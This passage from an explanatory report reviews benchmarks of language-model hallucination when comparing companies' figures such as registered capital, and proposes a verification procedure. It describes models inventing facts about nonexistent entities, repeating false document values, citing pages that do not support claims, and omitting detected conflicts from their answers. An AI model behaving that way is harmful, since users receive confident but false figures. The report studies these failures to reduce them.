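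These projections depend on the hallucination rate staying the same, and it may not. The AA-Omniscience questions that Fable 5.2 fails are often about subjects that appear in its training data, such as a court case whose county it can't recall. A completely unfamiliar company name might trigger a refusal more reliably, as the invented basketball player did in the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, and the true error rates would then be lower than projected.

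Giordano and Razniewski tested the extreme case with 100 entities that do not exist. Some were absurd, such as the "National Archive of Future Events", and others were plausible, such as the "Mediterranean Logistics Coordination Agency". The correct response was an empty list.

| Model | Entities with invented facts (of 100) | Invented statements | Statements per such entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | about 10 |
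| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | about 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | about 7 |

GPT-5.4 declined in 78 cases, so a capable model does often decline when a name is unfamiliar. But all three models sometimes described things that don't exist, even though the prompt included instructions for unfamiliar subjects. The names of real small companies may be harder to recognise as unfamiliar than some of these invented names, because they usually combine a place, a trade and a common word, all of which a model has encountered many times.

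People are a partial exception to the pattern. In another part of the study, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities of any other kind, including organisations. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model more cautious about people. If they are right, a test that asks for strangers' birthdays could overstate how cautious a model is about companies.

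### From one figure to a comparison

Few studies test how well models recall company figures from memory. Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, asked models for historical stock prices, among other tasks, and reported serious hallucination. One remedy they tried was having the model write a query to fetch the price, much as KnowledGPT's programs fetched registered capital. A stock price on a given day is even harder to remember than registered capital, because each company has thousands of daily prices. The study also used models from 2023 and asked for one price at a time, so it does not provide a current error rate for comparisons.

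Nor does any rate for single facts convert directly into one. A model that knows a share *q* of the individual figures knows both for only *q*² of the pairs, if the two are independent. Suppose that it answers a share *g* of the questions for which it lacks what it needs. Then, leaving aside the rare lucky guess at an exact sum,

wrong single figures = (1 − *q*)*g*

hallucinated comparisons = (1 − *q*²)*g*.

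If the guesses are blind, a tester who checks only the order finds half as many errors, (1 − *q*²)*g*/2. The table applies the formulas to moderately obscure firms, for which the model can recall 60% of the figures, and to very obscure ones, for which it can recall 5%. The two values of *g*, 11% and 50%, correspond to the hallucination rates of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Figures known (*q*) | Answers without knowledge (*g*) | Wrong single figures | Hallucinated comparisons | Comparisons in the wrong order |
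|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% | 32% | 16% |
| 5% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% | 95% | nearly 100% | 50% |

For moderately obscure firms, a model would hallucinate comparisons more often than single figures, but a tester who checked only the order would find fewer errors. The gap in the order column may be even larger, because a model that knows one of the two values can do better than chance. For example, if it knows that one firm's capital is unusually high, it can guess that the other's is lower.

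The weakest assumption is that *g* is the same for both types of question. A question that names two companies gives the model two answers, one of which is right, so a model that would decline to state a figure may still choose between them. In the river and stadium test, Llama3-8B almost always named a winner, even where it gave no usable figure. The prompt for the choice asked only for a name, which explains part of the difference, but this result is still a reason to suspect that *g* is higher for comparisons. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, a model that always picks.

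A researcher could settle the matter with a fairly small test. China's company register is public, and 400 random pairs of small firms would be enough to estimate the rate of hallucinated comparisons to within about five percentage points. The researcher would need to ask each comparison question with the names in both orders, ask for each firm's figure separately, and record refusals for both types of question. This would measure *q* and *g* for the kind of company that existing tests leave out.

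## Two thousand public companies: correct, false and irrelevant documents

A benchmark from August 2026 tests what retrieval changes by giving models the same questions with and without a document. The questions are about more than 2,100 listed companies from 15 stock indices, and cover headquarters, founding year, industry and key people, one company at a time. None of the answers is an amount of money. Six models ran on servers hosted by the financial data company Bloomberg: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All six now have stronger successors.

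The indices range from the American S&P 500, with 498 companies, to those of Ghana (33) and Chile (23). China's CSI 300 supplies 191. The researchers collected the companies and facts automatically from Wikipedia, which seems to have picked up too much in places, since Japan's Nikkei 225 has 225 members but supplies 458 of the companies.

### One question under four conditions

For each question, the model has to pick one of four options and cannot answer that it doesn't know. In an illustrative question about Apple's industry, one of the wrong options is health care, the industry of Johnson & Johnson.

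| Condition | What the model receives with the question |
|---|---|
| No document | Nothing |
| Correct document | The opening paragraph of Apple's Wikipedia article |
| Misleading document | Johnson & Johnson's opening paragraph, with the name "Apple" in place of "Johnson & Johnson" |
| Irrelevant document | Johnson & Johnson's opening paragraph, unchanged |

In the last three conditions, the prompt tells the model to use the document "if helpful".

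The researchers describe the misleading documents in two incompatible ways. The table follows the more detailed description, in which Apple becomes a pharmaceutical company in New Brunswick, New Jersey. Elsewhere they write that they kept the company's own paragraph and replaced only the value in question. Such a document would resemble an outdated database entry, such as the 1.5 billion yuan that the 2023 test retrieved for Dongwu. A document with the wrong company's whole description is more like the result of a search that mixed up two firms, and it contains many more details that conflict with what a model may have learned about Apple. The two kinds of document could produce quite different results.

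### Accuracy without a document

The benchmark's appendix groups the companies by how often a model was right without a document. The groups seem to consist of whole markets, because each company has only one founding-year question, which a model gets either right or wrong. The table gives the midpoints of the lowest and highest groups for each model. Blind guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Founding year | Headquarters | Key people | Industry |
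|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93–100% | 80–99% | 58–98% | 80–99% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79–99% | 76–99% | 46–82% | 77–99% |
| GPT-5 nano | 54–95% | 64–98% | 38–79% | 78–99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52–88% | 38–94% | 38–77% | 73–96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22–76% | 52–98% | 25–84% | 77–96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19–35% | 28–76% | 23–65% | 65–89% |

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were all least accurate on founding years for the same group of companies, which appears from its size to be Ghana's. Claude was right about 22% of the time for that group, no better than guessing, compared with 76% for its best group.

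Other tests have found similar gaps. *WorldBench*, which asks models the same questions about different countries using World Bank data, found significant differences by region and income level. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of how well models recall lists of facts, every family of models did worst on African and Asian subjects. A small Chinese manufacturer would therefore be at a disadvantage because of its location as well as its obscurity, at least when the question is in English.

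Part of the gap between markets could reflect company size. To check this, the researchers divided each market's companies into five classes by revenue. Larger companies drew more correct answers in all four conditions, and the differences between markets remained significant after adjusting for class. But the classes are relative to each market, so the smallest fifth of the S&P 500, whose companies would be very large in Ghana, is in the same class as Ghana's smallest companies. The adjustment therefore shows that size matters within a market, but not that a Ghanaian and an American company of the same size would draw different rates of correct answers.

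### What a correct document adds

The researchers' appendix doesn't support their conclusion that retrieval is a "conditional amplifier" that helps most where a model is already strong. If that conclusion is right, retrieval would help least with obscure companies, where a model needs it most.

A higher final score does not necessarily mean a larger gain. In the five higher groups on founding years, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 40% without a document to 52% with a correct one, 52% to 63%, 58% to 67%, 64% to 71% and 76% to 85%. The final scores rise with the initial ones, but the gains are 12, 11, 9, 7 and 9 points. In the lowest group, the score barely moved. A model with an accuracy of *a* can also gain at most 1 − *a*, so GPT-5 can add only one point where it already scores 99%. If models always found the answer in a correct document, the gain would be exactly 1 − *a* and would shrink as prior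 knowledge grew.

Even these gains may not come from the documents. Many opening paragraphs don't contain the answer, so the researchers removed those questions from the correct-document condition, though not from the no-document scores that define the groups. For the CSI 300, this removed 96.3% of the questions about key people, which leaves about seven companies. A company whose short opening paragraph names its chief executive or founder is probably better known than most, and models may answer questions about it more accurately with or without a document. The average differences, with every model and group counted equally, fit this explanation well:

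| Attribute | Questions removed | Average difference between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | none | 0 points |
| Headquarters | 29.6% | +1 point |
| Founding year | 61.0% | +3 points |
| Key people | 86.0% | +12 points |

The zero for industry is suspicious because, in all 53 combinations of model and group, the score with a correct document is within one point of the group's midpoint without one. Some of these groups are so small that their scores have a margin of error of around ten points, so even two identical runs should differ by more than that. The most likely explanation is that both columns come from the same set of answers. That would also explain the odd result that Llama 3.1 8B picked the right founding year only 13% to 40% of the time when the paragraph it was given contained the year. If this explanation is right, the tables don't measure the value of a correct document.

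Better evidence comes from an older test with free-form answers. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, put nearly 1,300 questions on six subjects to six models, first without a document and then with a passage that contained the answer. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Subject | Correct without a document | Correct with a correct document | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 8.8% | 97.1% | 88.3 |
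| Names | 44.5% | 99.0% | 54.5 |
| Years | 54.0% | 99.0% | 45.0 |
| Locations | 57.5% | 92.5% | 35.0 |
| Drug doses | 57.8% | 86.3% | 28.5 |
| Sports records | 62.8% | 92.1% | 29.3 |

GPT-4o gained most on the subjects where its prior knowledge was weakest. Llama 3, which is closely related to the model that did so badly on founding years, went from 16% to 97.5% on questions about years. The subjects also differ in other ways, since a dose is harder to find in a drug guide than a score is in a news report. Still, a model with almost no knowledge of a subject can evidently find an answer in a document, which is what comparing two obscure companies requires.

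### Right answers lost to a document

For misleading and irrelevant documents, the benchmark reports how many of a model's right answers turned wrong once it received the document. The table gives the median across the groups.

| Attribute | GPT-5, misleading | GPT-5, irrelevant | Claude Sonnet 4, misleading | Claude Sonnet 4, irrelevant | Llama 3.1 8B, misleading | Llama 3.1 8B, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
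| Founding year | 63% | 1% | 81% | 75% | 64% | 56% |
| Headquarters | 58% | 0% | 70% | 39% | 75% | 34% |
| Industry | 55% | 1% | 90% | 26% | 88% | 42% |
| Key people | 44% | 5% | 57% | 65% | 37% | 31% |

GPT-5's results are the easiest to interpret. It almost never lost a right answer when given a paragraph about another company, so the losses of 44% to 63% with misleading documents must be due to their false content. These losses may even understate how readily GPT-5 accepts a false value. Most opening paragraphs name no key people, so many of the misleading documents probably contained no false name to copy, which may be why they did the least damage to answers about key people.

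The results for Llama 3.1 8B are much less informative, because many of its right answers were lucky guesses. In a typical group it was right on about 28% of founding years. With four options instead of two, the first section's formula for the share of questions that a model answers without guessing becomes *k* = (4*a* − 1)/3, where *a* is its accuracy. For *a* = 28%, that is 4%. The other 24 points are lucky guesses, and if the model guessed afresh when asked again, three quarters of them would turn wrong. It would lose 18 of every 28 right answers, or 64%, even without a document, which is the same percentage that the table gives for misleading documents. Separating the effect of the document from chance would have required asking each question twice without one.

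Chance doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4's losses, at least in the groups where its accuracy was high. In its best group on headquarters, it answered 98% of questions correctly, but it lost 27% of those right answers when given an irrelevant paragraph. On key people, irrelevant paragraphs did more damage than misleading ones. The forced choice may be partly to blame, if the model treated the document as its only permitted source and picked an option more or less at random when the document didn't help. That is only a guess, but if it's right, these numbers may not be a good measure of how often documents cause errors in normal use, where the model can reply that the document doesn't contain the answer.

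The researchers also conclude that larger models resist bad documents better. This holds for industry but not for founding years, where GPT-5 lost 63% of its right answers when given misleading documents, GPT-5 mini lost 60% and the still smaller GPT-5 nano lost 55%. GPT-5 also did worse than both smaller models on key people.

### Which false values models accept

ClashEval examines in more detail when models accept a false document. Wu and colleagues altered the answer in each passage, multiplying doses, records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10 and shifting years by up to a century. When a model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false value 61% of the time, GPT-3.5 63% and Claude 3 Opus 31%. Given a correct document, models kept their own wrong answer in only 4% to 7% of cases.

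The further a document's value was from a model's own answer, the less likely the model was to accept it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the reference document put at 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted 45 mg when a document gave that value, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg. For registered capital, a model could reject false values this way only if it could roughly estimate the true amount. A model can reject 300 mg because it has learned the drug's typical doses, but 3 million and 300 million yuan are both ordinary amounts for a company it has never encountered.

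Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own. Wu and colleagues based a correction on this. It ranks the probability of the model's own answer among its other answers given without a document, ranks the probability of the document-based answer among its other document-based answers, and keeps whichever ranks higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also kept its own wrong answer over a correct document in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%. For an obscure company the correction could only do harm, because the model's own answer would be invented.

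More recent models are, if anything, more likely to repeat false information they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates are far above GPT-5's losses in the company benchmark, but they include questions that the models couldn't have answered correctly anyway. The company benchmark counts only questions that a model had already got right, and it also showed the model the correct option, which could help it recall the answer.

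The obscurity of the fact made little difference when the model received only the sentence and the question, but it made a large difference when the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the false answer on 95% of the questions about the least popular subjects and 72% of those about the most popular. When Jeripity Venkata told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should rely on their own knowledge, the rate for the three commercial models fell to between 6% and 12%. This instruction is useful when the model knows the answer, as with the director of a famous film, but a model that doesn't know a company's capital would only replace the document's false figure with one it invented.

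Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, would point out conflicts between a document and facts they had learned. The researchers wrote false documents about 86 facts from psychology, economics and health that every model could reliably recall. On multiple-choice questions about these facts, the models mostly followed the document. Across this and two older sets of questions, they pointed out a conflict in only about a third of their answers. Some models identified the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. When the researchers embedded the false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible ones but only about a quarter of the most plausible.

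A wrong figure for registered capital would nearly always be plausible. Even a quarter is too optimistic for a small company, because Luo and colleagues used only facts that the models knew, and a model that has never stored the figure has nothing to compare the document with.

### From founding years to registered capital

The company benchmark's percentages do not carry over to questions about registered capital. Models had to choose among four options and could not abstain, and the rates for misleading and irrelevant documents cover only facts that the model had got right from memory. A model would probably recall very few such facts about a small private firm. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what may be the most likely effect of an irrelevant document on an obscure question: a model that cannot recall a firm's capital could take the figure from an entry for a subsidiary or a company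 with a similar name. GPT-5 lost almost no correct answers when given irrelevant paragraphs, but that doesn't show it would avoid this error.

Models also remember a founding year better than a sum of money, because the year never changes. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how well models recall companies' financial figures. It asked models more than 197,000 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 listed American companies in individual years from 1980 to 2022, and accepted answers within 10% of the true figure. Llama 3 70B was right for 54% of companies for 2017 but only 6% for 1995.

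The models gave more correct answers about larger companies, but also more wrong figures. For Llama 3 70B, a tenfold increase in market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 and the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2. Both could rise because the model was more likely to give no figure for a small company. This fits the suspicion, raised by the experiments on familiar names, that a model is more likely to guess about familiar companies. Shah and colleagues tested only listed companies, and their models are now at least two generations old.

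The readiness to accept a document's figure, right or wrong, probably does carry over. With correct register entries for both companies, a current model should nearly always get both figures right. With one false entry, it will most likely repeat the false figure, which may or may not reverse the comparison. In the invented pair from the first section, Stone Heron Valve has 20 million yuan and Lantern Ferry has 12 million. Suppose that one of the two entries is off by one of ClashEval's ten factors (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10) and that the model repeats the false figure. The order flips if Stone Heron's figure is multiplied by one of the three smallest factors, which put it below 12 million, or if Lantern Ferry's is multiplied by one of the four largest, which put it above 20 million. These are 7 of the 20 possible errors. In the other 13, the model names the right company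 but gives one wrong figure.

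## Partial evidence and live web search

Suppose a model searches for the registered capital of the two invented companies from the first section. It finds Stone Heron Valve's register entry, which lists 20 million yuan, but nothing on Lantern Ferry Packaging. The model should then report the one figure and state that it did not find the other. If it makes up a figure for Lantern Ferry instead, its answer will be more convincing than if it had made up both figures, because half of it is true and comes with a link.

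Knowing one value also makes a model more likely to guess the order correctly. If 80% of small companies have less than 20 million yuan, a model that picks Stone Heron will be right about 80% of the time. A careful model could say that Stone Heron is probably larger because most small firms have less, instead of presenting a guess about Lantern Ferry as fact.

### Comparing companies from their filings

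*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test of financial analysis with an error category for unsupported comparisons. Its 7,500 questions draw on documents that 43 companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2020 and 2025. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. A language model generated the questions and reference answers, two models checked them, and people reviewed those that passed.

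The cross-company questions require more than choosing between two names. One question is how Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, and Veracyte, which sells medical tests, described the impact of COVID-19 in their 2020 risk disclosures, and how the risks differed. On average, a cross-company question comes with five or six passages totalling about 44,000 words, compared with about 800 words for a single-passage question.

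In the main experiment, the researchers gave 17 models all the passages they needed, so no evidence was missing. Average accuracy still fell from 28.8% on single-passage questions to 10.1% on cross-company ones, a drop of 18.6 points. (The paper's abstract seems to have swapped this figure with the 14.35-point drop for questions about one company over time.)

An answer counts as correct only if it is complete. An incomplete answer with no errors counts as partially correct, so low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean many false statements. The table therefore also gives the share of answers with factual errors, calculated from the published counts.

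| | Correct, one passage | Correct, cross-company | Wrong, one passage | Wrong, cross-company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 43% | 44% | 15% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% | 15% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 14% | 18% | 32% |
| Fin-R1 | 57% | 3% | 18% | 60% |
| Human experts | 92% | 83% | 1% | 3% |

GPT-5's accuracy was about the same on both kinds of question, but its wrong answers nearly doubled. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, was the best model on single passages but was almost never fully correct on comparisons.

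The category closest to a hallucinated comparison is "comparative stance hallucination", stating that one thing is more or less than another without sufficient evidence. Jiang and colleagues counted 4,834 more of these errors on the cross-company questions than on the single-passage ones. The 17 models gave 42,500 answers to each set of questions, so this is about 11 extra errors per 100 answers. The researchers report the errors by model group (commercial, general open and finance-specific) rather than by model, so they give no separate rate for GPT-5.

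The count is probably somewhat high, because three language models judged each answer and an error type counted if any one of them named it. Some increase was also inevitable, since a question about a single passage gives a model little opportunity to compare companies.

The paper's examples show how a comparison can fail even when the evidence is available. In one answer, a model attributed another company's improved liquidity to the company Cadiz, whose cash position had worsened, and mixed 2021 data into a comparison for 2020. In another, a model gave the correct percentages of revenue, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year, which reversed the trend. A model could confuse two register entries in the same way.

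### When retrieval misses a company

Jiang and colleagues also tested models with passages that a retriever had selected. In 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the retriever did not find evidence for every company. The models then had to compare companies with more evidence about some than about others, as in the example of Stone Heron and Lantern Ferry.

For this test, the researchers used 500 cross-company questions that required at most five passages, and gave the models the retriever's top five. With the best retriever, GPT-5 answered 10.8% of the questions correctly and 49% wrongly, though some of the paper's tables label this model GPT-4.1. Whichever model it was, it answered only 29% or 32% of the cross-company questions wrongly in the main experiment.

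Missing evidence therefore seems to have caused many of the additional errors, but the test can't show how often the model should have abstained and didn't, because the grading scheme has no category for abstention. A sensible refusal could have counted as partially correct, wrong, or a "failure", the label meant for empty and irrelevant answers.

One likely reason for the missing companies is that the retriever searched for the whole question at once, so passages about one company could take up all five places. Searching for each company separately, as KnowledGPT did in the 2023 test of two securities firms, would avoid this.

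### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

A system can abstain more reliably if it checks whether the evidence could answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call evidence sufficient if a plausible answer follows from it. Evidence is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive, contradictory or ambiguous. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. By the same rule, an entry for "Stone Heron" would be insufficient if two companies shared that name and nothing showed which one the user meant.

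Evidence can be sufficient by this definition and still be false, as the outdated entry for Dongwu in the 2023 test would be. The definition has the advantage that a system can apply it without knowing the right answer, and so can use it while answering real users.

To judge sufficiency automatically, the researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro first break each question into smaller ones, including any calculations, and answer those. In the registered capital comparison, one smaller question would be what Lantern Ferry's capital is, which would make the gap obvious. With one worked example in its instructions, Gemini agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking only whether the text contained the reference answer matched the labels on 81%. That check would be nearly useless for comparing two companies, because the reference answer is a company's name, and any document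 about Stone Heron contains its name.

The human labels put 52 of the 115 cases in the insufficient category. The table shows what five models did with them.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10% | 56% | 35% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 73% | 19% | 21% |
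| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% | 20% |

The 40% figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro is based on only 52 questions, so its margin of error is about 13 points. The models also gave wrong answers in 3% to 25% of the cases with sufficient evidence, so better retrieval alone would not have eliminated the errors.

Adding documents can also make a model less likely to abstain. Without documents, the small model Mistral 7B declined to answer 29.8% of a set of questions that require several facts. With documents, many of them insufficient, it declined only 11.8%. Its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%, but its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. Training it to say "I don't know" on some examples raised its wrong answers to about 75%.

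These models date from 2024, and newer ones seem to be better at recognising that a figure is missing. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani), which the industry analyst AIMultiple updated in August 2026, tests whether models invent evidence for a metric that does not appear in a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided doing so in 98.1% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%. The test has only 204 questions, and it is easier to report that a metric is missing from one document than that half of a comparison is missing, because in a comparison the model can still name one of the two companies.

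### Answering only when it pays

Joren and colleagues rejected the rule that a model should decline whenever the evidence is insufficient, because their models answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly in larger test sets. Some of those answers came from parametric knowledge, but others were probably luck. The researchers' list of question types that a model can get right by chance includes a comparison of which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie.

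Their alternative combines the sufficiency verdict with the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. A simple statistical formula turns these into a predicted risk of hallucination, and the system abstains when the risk is too high. Whoever runs the system sets the threshold, so a hospital could set a lower one than a trivia app and get fewer but safer answers.

Joren and colleagues found that using the sufficiency verdict together with the model's confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised the share of the system's answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points. On questions from Wikipedia, the gain was over 10 points for Gemma when it answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk, and over 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. The verdict did not improve Gemma's accuracy on the harder questions that require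 several facts.

The strict rule is probably better for two obscure companies. When one of the two figures is missing, the model will seldom have learned it in training, so most of the correct answers the rule would prevent are lucky guesses.

A system can also respond to insufficient evidence by searching again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that breaks up a complex question and keeps searching for sufficient evidence before it answers. If such a system found only Stone Heron's capital, it could run another search for Lantern Ferry's.

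### What web search changes in long answers

Live web search can reach far more than a fixed set of documents, but the model has to find the right page and report it accurately. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming, where citations are uncommon.

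A language model then judged up to five claims from each answer. It looked for the cited source, read the full text where possible, including PDFs, and checked whether the source existed as cited and whether it fully supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, but a claim did not count as a hallucination if a technical problem kept the judge from opening the source. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether the sources existed and 88% of the time on whether they supported the claims.

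The hallucination rate in this test is the share of checked claims that failed. For programming, it is the share of answers that contained at least one invented package, function or similar error. The table compares two models with and without search. Newer models have since replaced both.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
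| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, which ran with its reasoning mode on. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on programming, but these increases could be due to chance.

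The hallucination rates without search probably overstate the gaps in the models' factual knowledge. A model without search has to cite sources from memory, and a true statement attached to the wrong paper counts as a hallucination. Search gives the model real pages to cite, so part of the improvement comes from better citations rather than more accurate facts.

Fan and colleagues found that, on the research questions, Opus 4.5's rate of false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Claims that the source did not support remained much more common, at 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers attribute some of these to papers available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

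A model with search might give a figure for Lantern Ferry's registered capital and link to a real page about Lantern Ferry that doesn't list it. A user who checks only that the link works would not notice that the page doesn't support the figure.

An error early in a conversation can also persist. Among the models Fan and colleagues checked on research questions without search, 4% to 20% of the false references in the first answer reappeared later. If a user asks for Lantern Ferry's capital, gets an invented figure, and then asks which company is larger, the model may reuse that figure instead of looking up the real one.

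### Why the tests disagree

On short questions, search looks far more effective. In a test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 got 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrong when answering from memory. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, which leaves at most 4.9% wrong. The two tests may have used different settings, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

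The difference between 5% and 30% or more is largely due to what each test counts.

| Test | Evidence | What counts as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Web search | A false short answer | At most 5% of answers (GPT-5) |
| HalluHard, research questions | Web search | A claim with a false or unsupportive citation | 30% of claims (Opus 4.5), 53% (GPT-5.2) |
| Fin-RATE, cross-company questions | Five retrieved passages | A factual error anywhere in a long answer | 49% of answers (GPT-5 or GPT-4.1) |
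| Sufficient Context, insufficient cases | Documents that do not settle the question | A false answer instead of a refusal | 15% to 40% of answers (five models) |

Comparing two companies' registered capital requires two short facts, so SimpleQA is the closest match in form. If a model finds each figure correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get both right for about 90% of pairs. Sources supported 70% of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions, and at that rate both figures would be supported for 49% of pairs. The first estimate is more realistic if search can reach the companies' register entries. But a search engine may not index a register that visitors have to search through a form, and then even a capable model may find only secondary pages with outdated figures, or nothing.

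Results also depend on whether a model searches at all. In HalluHard, the models with search used their providers' default settings, which normally let the model decide. In a separate experiment in the same study, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about real but little-known artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items but guess about the real ones. The experiment did not test whether a partly familiar name also makes a model less likely to search. If it does, a model could look up a company it has never encountered but answer from memory, possibly wrongly, about one like Dongwu.

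Web search adds little when the model already has the evidence it needs. In Fin-RATE, GPT-4.1 received all the necessary passages both with and without web search. It answered 811 of the 2,500 cross-company questions incorrectly with search and 812 without. Its errors came from how it used the passages, and the extra pages did not correct them.

### A procedure for comparing two companies

The failures in these tests suggest having the model find and read the records, then using ordinary code to check whether they can be compared and which value is larger.

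The first step is to identify each company by its unified social credit code, or to ask the user which company they mean if several match the name. This guards against confusing companies with similar names. Keeping the two companies' records separate also helps, which the model that attributed another firm's liquidity to Cadiz failed to do.

The system then searches for each company separately, so that results for one can't crowd out results for the other. It stores each value with its unit, source, date and the line of text where it appears. A program can check that the number occurs in that line and that the line occurs on the cited page. This would catch many of the claims HalluHard found that cited a real page but weren't supported by it. The search should be compulsory, even if the model has already given a figure in the conversation.

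For the two invented companies, the stored records might look like this:

| | Stone Heron Valve | Lantern Ferry Packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Registered capital | Registered capital |
| Value as listed | 2,000 | 12,000,000 |
| Unit | Ten thousand yuan | Yuan |
| Source | Official register | Official register |
| Date checked | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Value in yuan | 20,000,000 | 12,000,000 |

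Before comparing the values, the code checks that both are registered capital, not paid-in or net capital, and that their dates match. A date check would have flagged the undated 1.5 billion yuan for Dongwu and the 2021 data in Fin-RATE's comparison for 2020. If one record is older, the system should look for a newer one or state both dates in its answer.

If either value is missing, the code returns no winner. The model reports the value it has and says which one it could not find. The code makes this decision because the models Joren and colleagues tested often answered when their evidence was insufficient. The code should treat two conflicting values for the same company as a missing value unless the sources show which is current.

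The code then converts both values to yuan and compares them as numbers. Comparing the listed values without converting them would wrongly rank Lantern Ferry as the larger company, since 12,000,000 is more than 2,000. The 2023 system compared its values as text, which can also produce the wrong order. The model then writes the answer from the code's result and shows both figures with their sources and dates. A model can still misreport a correct result, so the code can check that the answer names the company the code selected.

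The procedure can't detect a false figure on a genuine page. In the first section's example, two searches that each succeed 90% of the time find both values for 81 of 100 pairs. If 5% of the values found are wrong, and these errors are also independent, both values will be correct for about 73 of those pairs. The other 8 or so will have at least one wrong value, though the order might still be right. The system would abstain on the remaining 19 pairs, where a model that always answered would have to invent at least one figure.

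Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on company figures. KnowledGPT carried out parts of it but did not check dates or convert units. Joren and colleagues tested the decision to abstain, but not on company registers. A proper test would have to include pairs with one missing entry, which the 2023 test lacked.
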